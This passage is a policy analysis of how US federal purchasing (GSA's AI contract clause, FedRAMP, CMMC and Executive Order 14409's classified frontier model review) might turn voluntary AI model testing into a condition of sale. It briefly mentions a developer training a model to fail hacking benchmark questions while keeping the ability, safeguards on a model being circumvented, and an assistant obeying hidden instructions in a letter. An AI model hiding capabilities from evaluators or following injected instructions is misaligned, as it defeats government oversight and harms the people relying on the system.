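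A clause like this would cover a large share of federal buying. GSA intends it for the Schedule and its other government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. But agencies can also sign their own contracts, so a vendor that rejected GSA's terms might still sell to a federal agency.

The clause was still a proposal when comments closed on August 3, 2026. GSA wanted feedback before choosing its next step, which could be a formal rulemaking or a "deviation" from its standard acquisition rules, which it can adopt more quickly.

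### OMB's AI memos and CAISI's work with GSA

The clause puts into contracts some of the AI policy that OMB has been making separately from FedRAMP. GSA's March draft cited two OMB memoranda. M-25-21 requires agencies to complete AI impact assessments, and the draft would have required vendors to supply information for them. GSA cited M-25-22 for its definition of American AI systems.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to stop agencies from buying AI models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas". OMB followed on December 11 with guidance that set disclosure and documentation duties for AI contractors and required agencies to revise their purchasing policies. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that OMB also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights.

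These rules on bias are the closest existing precedent for a testing condition, because they make a sale depend partly on how a model behaves. Under GSA's June draft, a vendor that failed to fix a violation after written notice could lose its contract and have to pay reasonable costs of removing the system. OMB and GSA set these conditions through purchasing policy, without changing FedRAMP's certification. The rules also show the danger of setting a condition before defining what counts as passing. A vendor could not know in advance whether its model was "neutral" enough, and it would have the same problem with a contract that required a "safe" model without naming a test.

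GSA also brought in CAISI through its purchasing side. Under the agreement NIST announced on March 18, 2026, CAISI helps GSA evaluate AI for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. The two offices plan to write guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and build tools for measuring their performance afterward. Their evaluations cover performance, security and functionality in the daily work of federal staff, so they are more likely to show whether an assistant summarizes claims accurately than whether its model could help design a pathogen.

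The announcement gives GSA's buyers access to people who know how to test models, though it doesn't describe any requirement that vendors submit them. CAISI's methods could supply the benchmarks that the March draft would have let the government run.

All this makes FedRAMP a less likely place to require tests of how models behave. Its early 2024 draft framework for the first AI fast track would have required benchmark scores, but OMB and GSA have since put their rules on model behavior into purchasing policy. GSA's March draft mentioned FedRAMP mainly to give its incident procedures priority over conflicting contract terms. None of the new arrangements clearly provides for capability tests with the safeguards off. Contracts look like the better place for those tests too, because a contract can reach the developer and does not depend on what "security" means in the Act.

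FedRAMP could still do tasks that suit it, such as checking that the model an agency uses is the one that was tested. It might also help enforce a contract condition without changing its own rules. A vendor must already be available through the Multiple Award Schedule to qualify for FedRAMP's fast track, so if GSA put a testing condition into Schedule contracts, AI companies that wanted the fast track would normally have to accept it.

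## Whether a voluntary review becomes a condition of sale

GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026, after three versions and two rounds of comments. A later version could require vendors to show that their models have been tested, but only if a recognized test exists. In June 2026 the White House ordered officials to develop one for the most capable models, though developers may decline to take part.

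Jessica Tillipman, who leads George Washington University's program in government procurement law, expects federal purchasing to turn the voluntary review into a requirement without any licensing law. FedRAMP is one of her two main examples of how that happens.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and gave officials 60 days to build the review. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, led the work, and NIST was only consulted. Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

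1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer may ask for a determination while its model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
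4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The section closes with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The list does not mention buying them, so an agency that refused to buy an untested model would probably not contradict the disclaimer, although the refusal would fit poorly with the order's tone.

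An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. According to Tillipman, the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, and twelve days later the president signed a version with 30 days. That is a maximum, so a developer could provide access to a model for three days and still be taking part. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before agencies can buy it.

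Only part of the process is optional. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all", according to Breaking Defense (2026). A developer can decline to hand over its model early but cannot stop the NSA from assessing it. The agency could presumably test a released model as an ordinary customer would, with the product's filters on. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order also gives nobody a right to sue over it.

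### How Tillipman expects the choice to disappear

Her argument has four steps.

1. The executive branch sets up a central framework for judging a technical risk, as a matter of policy.
2. Agency buyers rely on the framework because they lack the expertise, test facilities and threat information to judge the risk themselves. No agency wants to be responsible for choosing the model that later causes a major cyber incident.
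3. Going through the process becomes a practical gate to federal sales.
4. Congress or the acquisition rules turn the gate into a formal requirement.

The executive order completed the first step. Tillipman sees a sign of the second step in CAISI's March 2026 agreement to help GSA evaluate AI for federal buyers.

The third step can happen in two ways. Suppose the benefits office asks companies to bid for its chat assistant contract. It could require participation in the review and reject any bid without it. Or it could consider every bid but give a better risk rating to companies whose models had been through the review. A company that lost narrowly under the second arrangement would have good reason to volunteer before the next competition. Tillipman thinks the second arrangement is often more powerful at first, because it changes what companies do before anyone announces a mandate.

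The pressure can also reach developers that have no federal contract. A main contractor certifies that it complies with its contract. If its AI supplier's failure makes that certification false, the contractor may face a claim under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. It therefore has a strong incentive to write the government's terms into its agreements with suppliers.

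The major developers had already shown that they would cooperate. OpenAI said within days of the signing that it would give the government early access, and Anthropic called the order an important step. Both already sold to the government and wanted to sell more.

### Checking the steps against FedRAMP and CMMC

Tillipman's second example is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's program for checking that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. She traces it to a 2010 executive order that set government-wide rules for handling such information.

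| Step | FedRAMP | CMMC | Frontier model review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy creates a framework | OMB memorandum, December 2011 | Executive order on sensitive information, 2010; first CMMC model, January 2020 | Executive order, June 2026 |
| Buyers rely on it | 390 agency authorizations by June 2017, and 926 by July 2019 | Pentagon only | CAISI's agreement with GSA is the nearest thing |
| Practical gate | Partial: 15 of 24 agencies sometimes bought outside the program in 2019 | Weak until contracts required it | No public evidence yet |
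| Law or contract rule | FedRAMP Authorization Act, December 2022 | Defense contract rule, November 2025 | None |

Both programs became formal requirements, as Tillipman says. But FedRAMP took eleven years to be written into statute, and CMMC took about fifteen to go from the 2010 order to a contract rule. If new models keep arriving every 13 weeks, developers would release about 44 generations in eleven years.

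The dates also weaken her claim that FedRAMP "quickly" became a practical requirement. Most of the agencies in GAO's 2019 survey still sometimes bought cloud services outside the program. FedRAMP was a real barrier for a small company without a sponsor, but a large vendor that agencies already depended on could get around it, as Microsoft did with GCC High.

A bigger difference is that FedRAMP and CMMC began with instructions to agencies. OMB's 2011 memorandum required agencies to use FedRAMP when they authorized cloud services. Many neglected that duty, but vendors felt the effect as agencies complied. The 2010 order on sensitive information was also an instruction to agencies. Executive Order 14409 doesn't address which models agencies may buy, so the benefits office is free to choose one whose developer has had no contact with the NSA. FedRAMP and CMMC are therefore good evidence that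 a duty on buyers becomes a condition for sellers, but weaker evidence that a voluntary program for sellers becomes one.

CMMC also shows how much industry can change a requirement before it takes effect. The first version had five levels and would have required an outside assessment of every contractor it covered. After contractors objected, the Pentagon announced a revision in November 2021 that had three levels and let many companies assess themselves. The Pentagon took another four years to put the requirement into contracts and is phasing it in. Tillipman writes that contractors rarely abandon the customer and instead "fight over the terms". A testing condition could survive similar objections but lose its most important part, the outside tester.

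In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study on what cybersecurity purchasing rules could teach agencies about AI. CSET expected procurement rules to become a way of enforcing good practice on AI suppliers too. The Pentagon at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance, then created CMMC because it could not rely on their word. That history suggests agencies would face the same problem if AI developers reported their own test results.

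Tillipman also writes that such frameworks outlast the administrations that create them. Her two examples have, but FedRAMP took down its 2024 fast-track framework for AI a week after Trump returned to office, and OMB later abandoned the software security attestations. A framework that rests only on an executive order is easy to revoke until agencies and vendors have built their routines around it.

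### A faster route through purchasing

The rules against ideological bias in AI moved much faster. Trump signed the order behind them on July 23, 2025, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. According to Tillipman, the Department of Energy then made compliance "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and told its contracting officers to add an AI clause that also binds subcontractors.

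The Pentagon followed on October 20, 2026, with templates that its buyers can use to demand documentation from vendors and write the principles into contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relied on DefenseScoop's reporting. The largest federal buyer thus had standard contract language fifteen months after the president's signature.

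That order is probably a better guide than FedRAMP to how quickly a White House could impose a testing condition. But it was about purchasing from the beginning and never went through a voluntary stage. OMB, GSA or individual agencies would have to make a further decision to connect the frontier review to sales.

The administration seems to have considered something close to a condition of sale. In May 2026, its cyber office was working on a framework that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments deployed them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order Trump signed four weeks later does not include that requirement.

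### The framework since August

The White House said on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials previewed it the next day for companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (Daily Signal, 2026) reported that the framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, though officials were considering including them.

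The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration did not plan to publish it, so much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or which trusted partners would get early access.

On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the framework's text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer, including whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

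The government had meanwhile shown that it could restrict a model without either the framework or a contract. In June it required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable, a new model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it did so under export control law, apparently because Amazon had reported that someone could get around the model's safeguards. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

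Within two weeks of the Fable decision, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, concluded from this that the order had set up an involuntary preapproval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

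These episodes support Tillipman's prediction that the review would not stay voluntary, but not her expectation that the compulsion would come through purchasing. In June it came through export controls and a request. A government with those tools has less need to work through contracts. Contracts could still matter for routine cases, because export controls are a clumsy way to get every new model tested. They interrupt customers who already use the product, while a purchasing term would take effect before agencies depend on it.

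### The terms agencies have written so far

None of the major purchasing documents made public since June appears to reward participation in the review. But agencies issue thousands of solicitations, and one that does could easily go unnoticed.

GSA's final clause comes closest to making review a condition of sale. It keeps the government's right to run automated assessments of a vendor's language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Agencies can now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft let them suspend it until the vendor fixed a performance problem. The clause lets the government test a product it is buying, but accounts of the text mention no duty to submit the underlying model to CAISI or the NSA first.

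Industry narrowed this clause too. Most of the "unbiased AI" language is gone, and vendors must instead make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factually. The clause now applies only when the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and handles government data directly, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) reported that some groups that had criticized earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the terms would work in practice.

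The June draft would have given model developers duties of their own, but the final version passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This change makes the clause a worse vehicle for model tests. Nvidia had asked for it, arguing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

Suppose Perplexity sells an agency a search tool that uses Claude. If Anthropic hosts the model, it receives the agency's questions, so the clause can apply to it. If another company hosts Claude and Anthropic never sees the data, the clause may bind the host but not Anthropic, the only company that can give testers a version without safeguards.

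The rule makes sense for a clause about protecting data, and the same logic keeps model tests out of FedRAMP. GSA's clause also refers to FedRAMP directly. Vendors may generally store and process government data only on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services, unless the contracting officer consents in writing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. This is an example of Tillipman's fourth step, because a contract clause relies on a program that began as a memorandum nearly fifteen years earlier. A future clause could cite a model test report in the same way.

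The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, contains no purchasing term either. It is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, have an internal team check those controls, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that there is no formal way to enforce the accord.

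At a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and aim for a board review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones concerned federal sales.

The accord may nevertheless be easier for buyers to adopt than the NSA's review. A contracting officer who cannot see a classified benchmark could ask a vendor for its latest audit report. But the auditors would examine whether a company's controls work, not what its model can do, and the company would choose and pay them. Microsoft, a major seller of AI to agencies, did not sign the accord.

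### Proposals that copy FedRAMP

The idea of borrowing FedRAMP for AI predates the order. In 2024, a Homeland Security official called for a FedRAMP-like process for generative AI. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation went further and proposed making model testing a condition of federal contracts. Its proposal fits Tillipman's account of purchasing power, except that the group wants the condition stated openly from the start.

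Tillipman's preferred design resembles FedRAMP more than the system she criticizes does. CAISI would publish a common testing method, accredited private assessors would run the tests in secure facilities, and the NSA would supply classified threat details in a confidential annex. Splitting up the testing would also avoid giving one institution early access to every powerful model. She acknowledges that CAISI lacks the money and legal backing for the job, which she regards as a matter for Congress.

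Like FedRAMP, the design separates those who write the standards from those who do the testing, so it would have the same problem of assessors who depend on the companies they examine. Tillipman's article does not say who would pay the assessors. It also does not say who could reject a model after a bad result, which was the difficulty with GCC High.

Neither these proposals nor the Federation of American Scientists' research-center plan would have FedRAMP itself run or require model tests. Their sponsors treat FedRAMP as a pattern for a new institution, which is the more natural use of it given its assessors' expertise and the scope of its statute.

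### Where the comparison with FedRAMP weakens

FedRAMP publishes its requirements, so a payroll company can read every control before it applies. An agency official can also read the resulting package. A developer facing the NSA's benchmark may not know the threshold or learn its own result, and the order gives it no way to challenge the decision. Tillipman adds that a company could contest the visible terms of a solicitation through the ordinary procurement process, but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them.

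Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. A company that fixes its firewall to match FedRAMP's list serves the program's purpose, but a developer that studied the questions on a hacking benchmark could train its model to fail them while leaving the ability in place. Tillipman accepts confidential test questions for this reason. She objects to keeping the standard secret as well, and a government could publish the kinds of skill it measures and the process for appeals without revealing any questions.

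Unlike a FedRAMP certification, a covered designation is also a warning that a model is unusually capable of cyberattacks. Tillipman calls it closer to a risk label than a seal of approval. The same capability may attract buyers, because the order directs CISA to help agencies, hospitals and utilities get covered models for defense where appropriate. A vendor can advertise that it took part in the review.

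That credential would be of little use to the benefits office. It would cover only cyber capabilities and would not show whether the chat assistant obeys instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. A less capable model might get no designation, even if it handled the claims well.

Another difference is that an agency could easily replace most of FedRAMP's hundreds of vendors, but only a handful of developers make frontier models. If all of them take part voluntarily, a purchasing condition would change little for them beyond making it harder to quit. It would mainly affect newcomers, which would have to pass a test whose terms only established companies have seen. If one of the large developers refused, agencies might find its model too useful to give up, as they did with GCC High.

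The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the opposite danger, that a voluntary system will miss risks if major developers decline to participate, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. A purchasing condition could solve the participation problem, at least for developers that want federal customers, but it would not fix narrow criteria or a short review.

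The hardest difference to fix is the government's recent record as a customer. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a contract dispute over limits the company wanted to keep on military uses of its models. In response, the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic sued, and by June a court had temporarily blocked both measures. By late October, the company was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the Pentagon's label, which suggests that some rulings had gone against it.

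Tillipman argues that other developers cooperated so readily because they had seen the consequences of defiance in the dispute. If that is right, the dispute makes a purchasing condition more likely to work, but it also gives developers reason to fear one. FedRAMP's director can refuse a vendor only under published rules, whereas no such rules would limit an official who wanted to use a secret benchmark against a company that had fallen out with the administration. Even an honest designation might look like retaliation if Anthropic received it.

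A developer in that position has a motive to give testers as little as it can. Model tests depend on cooperation much more than cloud assessments do, because testers often need the developer's help to get the best performance from the model. If a government uses its buying power to punish one developer for keeping its own limits on use, it may find it harder to get an honest test from the next developer. Published thresholds, a right to see one's own results and a way to appeal would reduce developers' fear of such punishment. FedRAMP had developed public requirements long before Congress wrote the program into law.
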